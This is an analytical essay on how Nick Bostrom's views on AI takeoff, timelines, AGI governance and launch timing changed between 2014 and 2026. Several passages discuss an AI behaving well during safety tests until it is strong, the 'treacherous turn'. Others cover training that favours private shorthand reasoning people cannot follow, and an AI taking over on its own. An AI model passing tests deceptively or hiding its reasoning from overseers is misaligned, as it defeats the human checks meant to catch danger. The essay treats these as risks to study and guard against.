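Bostrom told Bullas that in 2014 it was not obvious how much AI would change the world before a takeoff began. One could imagine AI being hardly useful for anything until some laboratory stumbled on a key insight and developed superintelligence internally, while the rest of the world noticed very little. He said it now looks more as if important applications come before fully general AI. He expected more of them "unless we get an intelligence explosion within the next few years".

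This softens the book's claim that progress could be discontinuous because one missing insight was holding it back. Bostrom moved away only from the version in which AI isn't useful until someone has that insight. Today's methods might produce excellent translators, tutors and programmers and still lack something essential, such as the ability to keep learning on the job for years. AI companies could then earn large profits for a decade before somebody found what was missing and capability jumped.

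Bostrom thought the main effect of useful early systems was political. In 2014 most people treated AGI as science fiction. By the spring of 2024 the White House had issued statements, Britain had hosted a summit, and he had been at a big conference in Brussels the day before he spoke to Bullas. He attributed this change mostly to people's experience of impressive AI systems such as chatbots.

The extra time helps even if the takeoff is fast, because people would then have to rely on what they had prepared in advance. If eight years of increasingly capable chatbots precede a two-week takeoff, governments have eight years to plan, but researchers still have only two weeks with machines smarter than they are.

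Bostrom compared the period before the takeoff to the history of chess. He told Bullas that for about ten years, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat any person or computer playing alone, until computers became so good that the grandmaster no longer helped. He expected a similar period with AGI, when people and machines would do best together, but did not say how long it would last.

Weaker systems could also cause a catastrophe. Greenberg asked about Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball. The black ball stands for a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom replied that a black ball would probably come from something that "intermediate levels of AI" make possible. His examples were a tool for designing biological weapons, and surveillance or automated propaganda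 that disrupts society.

His reason was that AI timelines look "fairly short", which leaves little time for other inventions to cause a catastrophe first. If technologies unrelated to AI carry a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, the risk is about 1 per cent over ten years, compared with almost 10 per cent over a century. The 2014 book was mostly about what machines might do after passing the human level, so this concern with less capable systems adds to it.

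### Takeoff speed, dates and a single leader

Bullas asked whether Bostrom foresaw how quickly the public would adopt ChatGPT. Bostrom answered by distinguishing the time until AGI from the time between AGI and radical superintelligence. He said that in 2014 he had thought a slow takeoff was less likely than a fast or intermediate one, and that he still thought so.

| Takeoff | The 2014 book | Bostrom in spring 2024 |
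|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days; weeks in a later chapter | Hours to weeks, or perhaps a few months |
| Moderate, or "intermediate" | Months or years | Some months to a few years |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Decades |

After describing the intermediate case, he said "something like that" was most likely. He may have meant only the intermediate case, or both the fast and intermediate cases. The broader reading is safer because he had just named both. Either way, he kept the book's main claim about speed and stated it more explicitly than in 2020. He told Fridman then that an explosion was fairly likely, but did not compare it with a takeoff lasting decades.

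Bostrom used "fast" more broadly in 2024 than in the book. A three-month takeoff was moderate by the old definition and could be fast by the new one, so it is better to compare his statements from different years by duration than by label.

He gave Bullas little argument for expecting this speed. He came closest when he recalled why AI had fascinated him as a teenager. Once machines are better than people at inventing things, he said, they will carry science and technology forward "at digital speeds". That is part of the book's feedback argument, but he did not mention recalcitrance or say whether each improvement would be easier or harder to find than the last.

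Bostrom told Bullas that the early arrival of useful systems had made policymakers pay attention, and that he still thought a takeoff lasting decades less likely. Recall's *Are We Headed For AI Utopia Or Disaster?* (2024), a machine-written summary of his June appearance on Chris Williamson's podcast *Modern Wisdom*, mentions "a gradual takeoff scenario" that gives politics and the public more influence. The phrase appears under a heading on the biggest surprises in AI, about 74 minutes in. Because the wording is the software's, it does not show that Bostrom had come to expect a slow takeoff.

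He named no year for AGI or superintelligence. "Fairly short" is a slightly stronger claim than his 2023 remark to The New York Times that timelines were shorter than before, since a shorter timeline can still be long. But it could mean five years or twenty. The exception he made for an intelligence explosion in the next few years is more telling, because he treated it as a real possibility, much as he had when Read asked him about AGI in 2023.

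In his 2014 book, Bostrom wrote that a fast takeoff was likely to leave one project far ahead of the rest, while a moderate one might or might not. He was less definite in 2024, when he told Bullas that the world could still end up either as a singleton or with several competing powers at the top. He guessed that the arrival of advanced AI "might increase the probability" of a singleton, but said this was "by no means a given".

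He told Greenberg that if a singleton does form, the transition to advanced AI is perhaps the most likely way for it to happen. This does not mean that AI will probably lead to a singleton. He said one could form if a single actor gained enough power to impose itself on the world, or if new technologies made it easier for everyone to coordinate. Only the first route requires a decisive strategic advantage. He still thought AI might push the world towards a single leader, but he expressed more doubt than in the book and did not repeat its claim that a fast takeoff would probably produce one.

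### An economy that doubles every few months

Bostrom's most dramatic figure from 2024 came in the BCG Henderson Institute's podcast episode *Deep Utopia with Nick Bostrom*, where he mentioned scenarios in which "maybe the economy would be doubling every few months". Metacast, a podcast directory, dates the episode to 18 September 2024. The institute, which belongs to the Boston Consulting Group, introduced him as a philosopher "who thinks the economy could double every few months", which makes a scenario he qualified with "maybe" sound more like a forecast.

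The world economy now grows by roughly 3 per cent a year, so it doubles about every 23 years. If it doubled every three months, it would be 16 times larger after one year and 256 times larger after two.

Growth like this requires almost complete automation. Suppose machines can do 90 per cent of the tasks in the economy in unlimited amounts, but people still have to do the other 10 per cent, and everything produced needs both. Even if everyone moved to the remaining tasks, output could rise only tenfold. An economy doubling every three months would reach that limit in ten months. For that pace to last two years, the share of tasks that need people would have to fall to about 0.4 per cent.

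Bostrom expects automation to replace nearly all human work if AI succeeds. He told Greenberg that the result could be "something approximating full unemployment", because there would be almost no demand for human labour once AI could do everything better and more cheaply. He told Bullas that there are some exceptions, since buyers may pay extra for handmade goods and spectators may prefer to watch human athletes even if robots can run faster.

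His interviewer at BCG Henderson Institute, the economist Philipp Carlsson-Szlezak, doubted this. He argues that the economic effects of technology have long lagged behind expectations, and he and Bostrom disagreed about mass unemployment. Every technology so far has left essential work to people, and history supports Carlsson-Szlezak's view of any technology that does the same. But it is a poor guide to a machine that leaves people no essential work, so much of the disagreement is about whether such a machine is possible and how soon it might exist.

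The economy's doubling time does not determine how long a takeoff lasts. Software can be copied in minutes, whereas factories, mines and power lines take months or years to build. In a fast takeoff lasting a week, machines would become superintelligent before the economy had grown noticeably, and rapid growth would follow. In a moderate takeoff lasting eighteen months, rapid growth could begin before the takeoff ended. If the economy doubled every three months from the start, it would reach 64 times its original size by the end.

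Such growth could not last throughout a thirty-year slow takeoff, because 120 doublings would multiply the economy by more than a trillion trillion trillion. But it could begin near the end of the takeoff or after it. It might even come without superintelligence, as in Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy run by software copies of human brains. Bostrom's scenario is therefore compatible with all three takeoff speeds and isn't evidence that he favoured any of them.

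### Did he change sides?

*Superintelligence* was mostly about danger and *Deep Utopia* is about success, so readers may naturally conclude that Bostrom had turned from a pessimist into an optimist. Bullas suggested to him that the first book was a little dystopian and the second utopian, while admitting that this might be too simple. The writer Robert Wright titled one chapter of his July conversation with Bostrom, *Life in an AI Utopia (Robert Wright & Nick Bostrom)* (2024), "Has Nick flipped on AI doom?"

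Bostrom's description of *Deep Utopia* counts against this reading. He told Greenberg that the book "isn't trying to sell utopia". In it, he sets aside the problems of aligning AI, governing its use and treating digital minds well to explore what would come after them. He thought the question deserved some attention, but that people should spend most of their effort on reaching such a future without destroying themselves first. On The Jeff Bullas Show he called solving the practical problems "a big if".

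Bostrom did tell Greenberg that he was "ultimately optimistic" about the possibility of a wonderful life in a world where people no longer need to do anything. But Greenberg had just asked him to assume that AI would not go horribly wrong, so his optimism was about how good life could be if AI goes well, not how likely that is. Someone could put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent in both 2014 and 2024 and still come to expect a much better life if catastrophe is avoided.

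Bostrom gave neither host a probability of catastrophe in 2024. When Greenberg asked how likely humanity was to draw a black ball, he said he did not know exactly. He added that with AI it is hard to decide what counts as an existential catastrophe, because a radically transformed world could be better or worse by many degrees. No figure shows that his estimate of the danger fell, and he told Greenberg that he had not changed his mind about *Superintelligence* in broad outline. In April 2023 he had said that his view of the risk was the same as before.

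He had come to worry more about the opposite mistake, never building superintelligence. In 2023 he told Read that public alarm might lead to a more or less permanent ban on advanced AI. The writer and podcaster Sam Harris spoke with Bostrom in September for *AI Utopia* (2024), and in his notes he listed "twin concerns" about the failure of alignment and the failure to make progress. Someone who believes that superintelligence could either kill everyone or make an extraordinarily good future possible has reason to fear both building it badly and never building it.

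Bostrom told both hosts that *Deep Utopia* had a secret purpose. Some group, perhaps in an AI laboratory or a government, may one day have to decide what kind of future to aim for, and he wanted them to have something to read first. The book could do this even if success were no more likely than failure. When Bullas asked how people should prepare for an AI utopia, Bostrom joked that they should start with his book. He then said that "we are not there yet" and that many pressing practical obstacles remained. He thought people should try to nudge AI development in a better direction while they still could.

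## 2025: superintelligence within a year or two cannot be ruled out

In a video interview that Adam Ford had published by May 2025, Bostrom said one cannot be confident that superintelligence will not arrive within "a year or two", though he thought it would probably take longer. He said it could come that soon because researchers may be missing a single insight that would improve all current large models. Lifeboat Foundation reposted the video on 17 May 2025 as *Nick Bostrom — From Superintelligence to Deep Utopia* (2025), so the two years end no later than May 2027.

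### An early date and a later expectation

Bostrom's refusal to be confident gives only a rough idea of the probability he had in mind. He presumably meant at least a few per cent, since someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could be very confident that superintelligence was more than two years away. His answer is otherwise consistent with many forecasts, as was his similar remark to Read in 2023.

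Bostrom was discussing AGI with Read, but superintelligence is a later milestone. For superintelligence to arrive within two years, AGI has to come first and the takeoff has to fit into the time that remains. By leaving the early date open, Bostrom also left open a takeoff of less than two years, which is fast or moderate in the 2014 book's terms.

He expects a longer wait, but this doesn't imply a fast or slow takeoff, since a ten-year wait could end with a takeoff lasting one month or seven years.

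According to a summary of his August 2025 interview with Wes Roth and Dylan Curious, who make videos about AI, Bostrom took timelines of under ten years seriously but allowed for ten to twenty years or more. That range is compatible with what he told Ford. But the wording is the summary's, so it is weak evidence of how likely he thought early dates were compared with late ones.

His choice of work also suggests that he took early dates seriously. The journalist Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, reports from a 2024 conversation that *Deep Utopia* might be Bostrom's last book, because books take years to write and he thought shorter projects were more appropriate at this point in history. Ough adds, without quoting Bostrom, that AGI is coming and time is short. In the same conversation, Bostrom described a stronger sense of humility about "how profoundly we are in the dark" on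 the big picture. Someone who believes that would probably give a very wide range of dates.

### One insight for every large model

The missing insight matters for the comparison with 2014 because it could lead to discontinuous progress. AI capability normally rises fairly smoothly, through many small improvements to chips, data and training methods. An insight that improves every current large model could have a much more sudden effect, because developers would already have the computers, data and trained models and would only need to add the insight.

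Suppose the best models gain 10 points a year on some scale of ability, and the insight is worth 30 points. If developers can apply it in two months, they get three years' worth of progress in that time. If they first have to spend three years building new data centres, the 30 points arrive gradually, and progress doubles in speed for three years rather than jumping. The mechanism therefore depends on the insight being quick to apply as well as powerful.

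This is a narrower version of the 2014 book's argument about a missing insight. Here the insight would improve models that are already useful, so the argument doesn't need the idea that AI would be almost useless until someone had the insight, which Bostrom had moved away from by 2024. In 2025 he still considered a discontinuity possible and used it to explain how superintelligence could come early, but he expected superintelligence to come later.

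A sudden jump does not guarantee a single leader, because an insight that works on every large model would also work for the discoverer's rivals once they learned of it. A company that can apply the insight in two weeks and keep it secret for six months may finish a takeoff alone. If one of its researchers publishes the idea on the first day, several companies make the jump together, and the one with the most computing power probably benefits most.

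### Systems that may become less like people

Bostrom also said in 2025 that new training methods may produce systems less like people. A year earlier he had been struck by how human-like language models were, which weakened one of the book's reasons for expecting AI to have alien motives.

Training by trial and error could make language models less human-like. A developer gives a model a mathematics problem, lets it try many approaches and strengthens whatever led to the right answer. A model that reasons in clear English gets the same reward as one that reasons in a private shorthand. If the shorthand is quicker, training that also rewards speed will favour it, and people will find the model's reasoning harder to follow. Experience with human-like chatbots would then be a poorer guide to later systems, even if those systems did not develop bad goals.

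His remark suggests that the relief of 2024 may be temporary. But he said only that systems may become less like people. Developers could choose to reward human-like reasoning even if it made systems perform somewhat worse.

### A plan for AGI that governments could use at once

Bostrom relied on short timelines most directly in a July 2025 working paper on who should build AGI, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025). He proposed that one or more companies should build it and let people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. He thought the AI industry already came fairly close to this, since anyone could buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, and large investors in countries friendly to the United States could probably negotiate stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic.

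He compares his proposal with three others:

| Model | Who would build AGI | Some of Bostrom's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | Excludes everyone in other countries; puts power in the hands of a security state |
| CERN, the European physics laboratory | Several governments together | Slow to set up; hard to protect from spies |
| Intelsat, the satellite consortium | Governments that hold shares and vote roughly in proportion to them | Needs a treaty and public money |
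| Open global investment | Companies with shareholders worldwide | "Very imperfect"; poor people would have little influence |

In the paper's abstract, Bostrom claims that his model has advantages "especially in scenarios with short AGI timelines". He also lists short timelines among the reasons to want a plan with a realistic chance of adoption. In the conclusion, he argues that an international agency for AI, like the one that oversees nuclear energy, could take many years or decades to develop, whereas governments could adopt his model immediately.

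For this argument, Bostrom only needs early AGI to be likely enough to plan for, which is roughly what he told Ford. He doesn't need to predict that it will happen. Suppose a treaty organisation takes eight years to establish. It would be five years late if AGI arrived in three years, and would have twelve years to spare if AGI arrived in twenty. Someone who sees a 30 per cent chance of AGI within eight years should see the same chance that a plan relying only on the treaty will fail, however good the treaty is.

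The two approaches can be combined. Bostrom suggests that a company could start under ordinary corporate law and governments could add a treaty later. If timelines are long, his model would lose most of its advantage in speed, and the case for it would depend on its other merits.

One of those is the strength of property law. In the version he released in August, Bostrom notes that the United States promised Britain full cooperation on atomic energy during the Second World War, then cut it off in 1946 once the bomb worked. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, but it can't override the Constitution that way, and the Fifth Amendment requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, including shares that foreigners own. He acknowledges exceptions, including the losses of Japanese Americans interned during the war.

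Bostrom recognises that this protection, even if it works in normal years, might not hold for a company close to building superintelligence. He thinks AGI companies may be more vulnerable to seizure than arms manufacturers because they could make enormous profits while employing few people, and the public might blame them for the loss of millions of jobs. His main answer is to give powerful people a financial reason to defend the company. He also suggests technical safeguards, such as data centres that keep running only while enough countries send them a coded message. If the data centres needed messages from at least four of nine countries, no single country could shut them down, but any six could by withholding their messages.

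### A fast takeoff would leave the decisions to a few people

Short timelines help Bostrom's proposal, but a fast takeoff makes it harder to carry out. He argues that ordinary regulation would then be too slow, and compares the problem to a military campaign, where commanders in the field have to use their own judgement because nobody can write rules quickly enough.

A plan that suits a short timeline can be the wrong one for a fast takeoff. Suppose a regulator needs nine months to draft a safety rule, consult the public and put it into force. If AGI is ten years away and the takeoff lasts two weeks, the regulator has time to write a dozen rules before the takeoff but none during it. If AGI arrives in six months and the takeoff lasts five years, the first rule takes effect three months after AGI, in time to affect most of the takeoff.

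Bostrom suggests bringing the company and the government closer together, perhaps through regular meetings between senior officials and the company's leaders, government representatives working inside the company, or a partnership. These arrangements could work in a takeoff lasting several months. In one lasting hours, they would help only if the officials were already in the building, understood what they were seeing and had authority to stop it. Bostrom accepts that the faster events move, the more the outcome depends on the values and competence of the people in charge.

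In the paper, Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely a fast takeoff is or how long a takeoff would last. He writes of "a potential intelligence explosion" that would put institutions under great strain, which shows that he still considered very rapid progress worth planning for. This doesn't add to his 2024 statement that a takeoff lasting decades was less likely than a shorter one.

He intends the proposal mainly for the period between now and full superintelligence. He hopes that after that, people will understand the situation better and superintelligent advisers will help them reform their institutions. In a fast takeoff, most of that period comes before AGI, so shareholders and governments would need to make their arrangements before AGI arrives.

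### One company or several

Bostrom offers two versions of the plan. In OGI-1, governments help a single company build AGI well ahead of everyone else. In OGI-N, several companies compete, much as they do now.

| | One company | Several companies |
|---|---|---|
| What the government does | May subsidise it, restrict rivals' access to chips, allow it to buy them or license only one project | Regulates all the companies without choosing a winner |
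| Time to pause for safety work | Potentially long, if the lead is large | Short, because a rival may carry on |
| Control over harmful products | The company can refuse to make them | A competitor may make them instead |
| Profits | Shareholders keep a monopoly's profits | Competition passes much of the gain to customers |

Bostrom says he is agnostic about whether close competition or a clear leader is better. He argues that if AGI is another general-purpose technology, like electricity, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If it could produce a misaligned superintelligence, the leader may need to stop at a critical point and test its safeguards. A company with a six-month lead can spend five months testing and stay ahead, but a company with a two-week lead can't.

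Bostrom's neutrality about whether one company or several would be better does not show that he had abandoned his 2014 expectation that a fast or moderate takeoff would probably give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He could be unsure whether a monopoly is desirable and still expect one.

A market with several companies can also end up with one winner if the takeoff is shorter than the leader's head start, as the book argues. Bostrom allows for a single winner when he suggests that investors could buy shares in every plausible contender, in case one of them "wins" and makes immense profits as a monopolist.

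Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute told Ough that AI seemed to be heading towards many systems rather than a single one that breaks out and takes over the world. He considered the single-system scenario outmoded, though he said the technology might change direction. The number of systems in 2025 is good evidence against a lone laboratory building the only serious AI, but weaker evidence about how many competitors would remain after a takeoff.

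The one-company version suggests that Bostrom did not assume a single leader would emerge early. He lists subsidies, chip restrictions and mergers as ways for governments to create a large lead, measures that would have little purpose if he were sure a large lead would emerge anyway. He also thinks the version with several companies may happen by default. These points concern the years before AGI, so they don't contradict his argument about the takeoff.

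The proposal becomes fragile if a company gains a decisive strategic advantage. Shareholders rely on courts to protect their rights, and courts rely on a government that can enforce their decisions. A company powerful enough to take over the world could ignore both. The plan works only if nobody gains that much power while it is in force, or if whoever does chooses to respect the rules. Wide ownership may make that choice more likely but cannot guarantee it.

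It is also possible to own most of a company without controlling it. Bostrom estimates that wealth invested in shares is distributed a little more equally around the world than power would be in an American government project. He gives shares a Gini index of about 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is complete inequality. He gives 0.96 for a project that only Americans control, even if each has equal influence, because they make up just 4.2 per cent of the world's population. This comparison shows who might receive the money more clearly than who would be in charge. In his own example of an AGI company, ordinary shares have one vote each and special shares have 1,000. If the founders held 1 per cent of the shares, all of them special, and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes.

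Even a very unequal result might leave everyone rich. Bostrom calculates that if one person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 per cent of them, everybody alive could have ten solar systems. He doesn't want to rely on this, because wealth on that scale might change how generous people are, and some people care about being richer than others. A government that feared losing everything would probably also be less reassured by a promise of future charity than by shares it already owned.

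### Objections from LessWrong

On 27 August, Ben Pace republished the paper on LessWrong. Bostrom wrote in a preamble that he did not have a very high level of conviction in the model and had developed it so that people could compare it with the alternatives. Commenters raised several serious objections, and Bostrom replied to them.

One commenter had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation because they feared adding to the risk of human extinction. By August 2025 Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. The commenter objected that the proposal would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom answered that the economy rarely ties rewards to a person's effect on extinction risk, and that there should be a presumption against taking money from people who followed the existing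 rules. Governments could still impose, for example, an extra 10 per cent tax on gains above a trillion dollars. That would limit the windfall, but early investors would still profit from what the commenter saw as a danger they helped create.

Another participant suspected that the plan would let the companies do whatever they liked, and saw nothing in it to stop a company or an AI from taking over the world. Bostrom replied that the government would regulate the companies and might even partner with them. He said that either the company or the government could stop a dangerous system, whereas in a Manhattan Project only the government could. He conceded that the paper does not specifically address an AI that tries to take over on its own, a problem he thinks all such plans share.

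A second veto helps less if the two sides make the same mistakes. If the company and the government each have a 60 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous system, and their judgements are independent, at least one of them will recognise it 84 per cent of the time. If both rely on the same test and the AI has learned to pass it, the second veto adds nothing. This could happen in the book's treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong. For its veto to be useful, the government needs its own tests and experts.

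A third critic thought the profit motive could corrupt a company, as it had in the tobacco industry. Bostrom pointed out that government officials and heads of charities also abuse their positions, and said the choice might depend on how much one trusts the people likely to run each kind of project. This is a reasonable reply to a general distrust of companies, but it relies heavily on judging a few individuals.

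Someone else asked whether the model could work in China, where investors have weaker legal protection. Bostrom replied that a Chinese version would by definition give foreign investors reasonably reliable rights, so weak protection made it less likely to come about but no less desirable. This is consistent, but it implies that much of the plan's practical appeal depends on strong property law. He added that he could easily imagine coming to favour other approaches, and that people would have to proceed "one tentative step at a time".

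In the sharpest exchange, a commenter wanted to shut down frontier AI development altogether. Bostrom replied that the paper compares ways of developing AGI and does not address whether anyone should develop it. He also said he thought AI was more likely to be aligned than to be shut down. This is not a prediction that alignment will succeed, because he gave neither probability and the comparison would hold even if alignment had a 15 per cent chance and a shutdown 5 per cent. The remark suggests that the permanent ban he had worried about in 2023 still looked fairly unlikely to him.

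He then argued that the commenter and their family would probably live longer if somebody developed AGI. Without it, they could expect to live for some decades, while an aligned AGI could make their lives extremely long and much better. For the sake of argument, he assumed that AGI would arrive in five years, which was not a forecast, and that it would kill everyone at once if it was misaligned, which he called "very far from a given". Even then, he said, a small chance of alignment would be enough to raise their life expectancy.

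Suppose someone has 40 years left to live and an aligned AGI would give them another 1,000 years. With AGI, their expected remaining life is 5 years plus 1,000 times the probability of alignment. This exceeds 40 years if the probability is above 3.5 per cent.

The commenter would have refused the gamble even with a 99 per cent chance of success, because extinction is permanent and nobody had asked the rest of humanity to consent. Bostrom had limited his claim to a "mundane perspective" that leaves out much of what matters. The calculation counts only the years of people already alive, not those of later generations, who would never exist if the gamble failed.

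## Early 2026: his paper on when to launch superintelligence

In early 2026, Bostrom worked out in full which launch date for superintelligence would be best for people alive now, a calculation he had sketched for a LessWrong commenter the previous August. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares a launch to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence is not safe either.

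As in his reply to the commenter, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the simulation argument, alien civilisations and digital minds with moral status. He thinks they matter but are harder to deal with.

Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong by mid-February. In a note at the top, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He had planned a second analysis based on reducing existential risk, which could easily reach a different conclusion, but he says it "might never get done". His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* showed that even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile if they lower that risk.

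### How much risk is worth taking

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Suppose a constant share *m* of people die each year. Their remaining life expectancy is then 1/*m* years, so a death rate of 2.5 per cent gives 40 years. Multiplying by *q*, the quality of each year, gives a quality-adjusted life expectancy of *q*/*m*. The values before AGI have the subscript 0, and those after a successful launch have the subscript 1. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

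$$(1-x)\,\frac{q_1}{m_1} > \frac{q_0}{m_0} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

For life expectancy without AGI he uses 40 years, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. He also considers a gain of only 20 years. The highest acceptable risks of annihilation are:

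| Life expectancy after AGI | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The figures in the top row are so high because the possible gain is so large. With a 96 per cent risk, people would have a 4 per cent chance of 1,400 years, an average of 56 years, which is more than the 40 they would otherwise have. Most people would still refuse, since they would almost certainly die at once. Bostrom recognises this, noting that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die. In later versions of the model he therefore values each extra year less than the one before, by raising the total to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. Doubling a lifespan then adds only 67 per cent to its value, which makes the coin toss a bad bet.

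The limit falls much further if people value each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, because most of the 1,400 years are then too far away to count for much. It drops from 97 to 44 per cent if life after AGI is as good as life now, and is 72 per cent if life after AGI is twice as good. The claim that people should accept very high risks therefore depends heavily on how much they care about living for centuries.

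The limit applies to the chance that everyone dies, which is lower than the chance of misalignment if a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive. If such a system killed everyone nine times out of ten, even certain misalignment would carry a 90 per cent risk of annihilation, which is below the 97 per cent limit. Bostrom makes this point to show how much risk the simple rule tolerates. He calls the real risk substantial but does not estimate it.

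### Choosing a date

Waiting can make a launch safer. Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction *g* each year, so an initial risk $p_0$ falls to $p_0e^{-rt}$ after *t* years, where $r=-\ln(1-g)$. But people keep dying in the meantime. The expected number of remaining life-years, if the launch happens at time *t*, is

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\,\frac{1-p_0e^{-rt}}{m_1}$$

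The first term covers the years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and the life expectancy afterwards. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best date:

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best date is now. Put another way, people should wait until the risk has fallen to $(m_0-m_1)/(m_0+r)$ and then launch. Without any safety progress *r* is zero, and this threshold is the 97 per cent of the simple rule. Faster progress lowers it, because each further year of waiting then achieves more:

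| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A reader of the LessWrong version who programmed the model found the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

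The longest waits come from a high initial risk combined with fairly slow progress. If the risk falls by 90 per cent a year, the safety work is done within two years. If it falls by 0.1 per cent a year, waiting reduces the risk so little that people do better to accept it, unless it is extremely high.

The model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. In the model, 2.5 per cent of people die every year, which gives the right life expectancy but the wrong pattern of deaths. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Most people are not old yet, so their risk of dying is low now and will rise later. With a death rate of 0.8 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the risk threshold for launching is about 6 per cent instead of 19. An AI that starts with a 20 per cent risk would need almost eleven years to reach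 that threshold, compared with eight months in the table. Other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war, could raise the death rate again, but Bostrom doesn't use them to justify his figure.

### Quick development, then a short pause

Nobody can launch AGI yet, and safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Bostrom therefore divides the time before a launch into the period before AGI exists and a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects research to speed up sharply at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help with their work, and then to slow down as they run out of easy problems. He assumes these rates:

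| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, before AGI | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| Phase 2a, first work on the real system | 3.6 months | 70% |
| Phase 2b, continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% |
| Phase 2c, harder problems | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Phase 2d, fundamental research | Indefinite | 2% |

Suppose AGI is available today and has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if launched. Phase 2a lowers the risk only to 35 per cent, because it lasts less than a third of a year, and Phase 2b lowers it to 26 per cent. Over the next five years the risk falls by 5 per cent a year, which brings it only to 20 per cent. With a 3 per cent discount rate, diminishing value for extra years of life, and life twice as good after AGI, the best pause is 1.3 years. The developers then launch a system with about a one in four chance of killing everyone, because the next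 five years of research would benefit people too little to justify waiting.

The best pause is zero if the initial risk is 1 per cent, 3.6 months if it is 5 per cent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 per cent. Bostrom concludes from eight such scenarios that the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

That range largely reflects the lengths he chose for the stages. The eight scenarios and seven levels of initial risk make 56 cases, and in 44 of them some pause is best. In 32 of those, the best pause ends exactly when one stage ends and the next begins, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. If Phase 2a lasted two years instead of 3.6 months, many of the best pauses would be longer. Nobody has measured how fast safety research on an AGI progresses, so the model is stronger evidence for pausing at a late stage than for any particular length of pause.

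The results are more extreme if someone can also bring AGI forward. Suppose AGI is 20 years away, the initial risk is 50 per cent and safety research before AGI reduces the risk by 5 per cent a year. The best plan is then to develop AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 18.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he doubts that anyone can change the arrival date of AGI enough to matter much, because that date depends on technical difficulty and on investment driven by fierce competition. He thinks the length of the pause is easier to choose and matters more.

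The best length for the pause also depends on the danger from other sources. With AGI available now and an 80 per cent initial risk, the best pause falls from 6.3 years to 2.6 if the death rate doubles once AGI exists, perhaps because weaker AI has made biological weapons easier to produce. If anti-ageing medicine instead cut the death rate to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, the best pause would be 18 years. He thinks a sudden rise in the death rate is more likely than a sudden fall, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials.

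### Tests that a dangerous AI might pass

In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is. It has one of seven levels of risk between 1 and 99 per cent, all equally likely, and researchers run a new test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20 per cent risk fails 20 per cent of the time. After seeing each result, the developers choose whether to launch or wait.

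Testing can make the best pause longer or shorter. In a scenario with AGI five years away, it lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In a scenario with AGI available now, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk rises from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. Bostrom concludes that developers should plan how to respond to evidence instead of fixing a launch date.

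His assumption about the tests is hard to reconcile with the treacherous turn. Suppose an AI is equally likely to have a 5 per cent or a 95 per cent risk of catastrophe. If it passes a test that works as he assumes, the probability that it is the dangerous kind falls from 50 to 5 per cent. But if the dangerous kind has learned to behave well during tests and passes as often as the safe kind, the probability stays at 50 per cent. Bostrom says the value of testing depends on the quality of the tests and on whether decision-makers act on the results. He does not model an AI that behaves well in order to pass, so he neither repeats nor withdraws what he wrote about this in 2014.

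### The takeoff in the model

Bostrom declines to define AGI and superintelligence precisely, because his argument does not depend on where one ends and the other begins. The paper therefore gives no estimate of how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence. It also gives no forecast for AGI, since its figures of 0, 5, 10 and 20 years are only scenarios.

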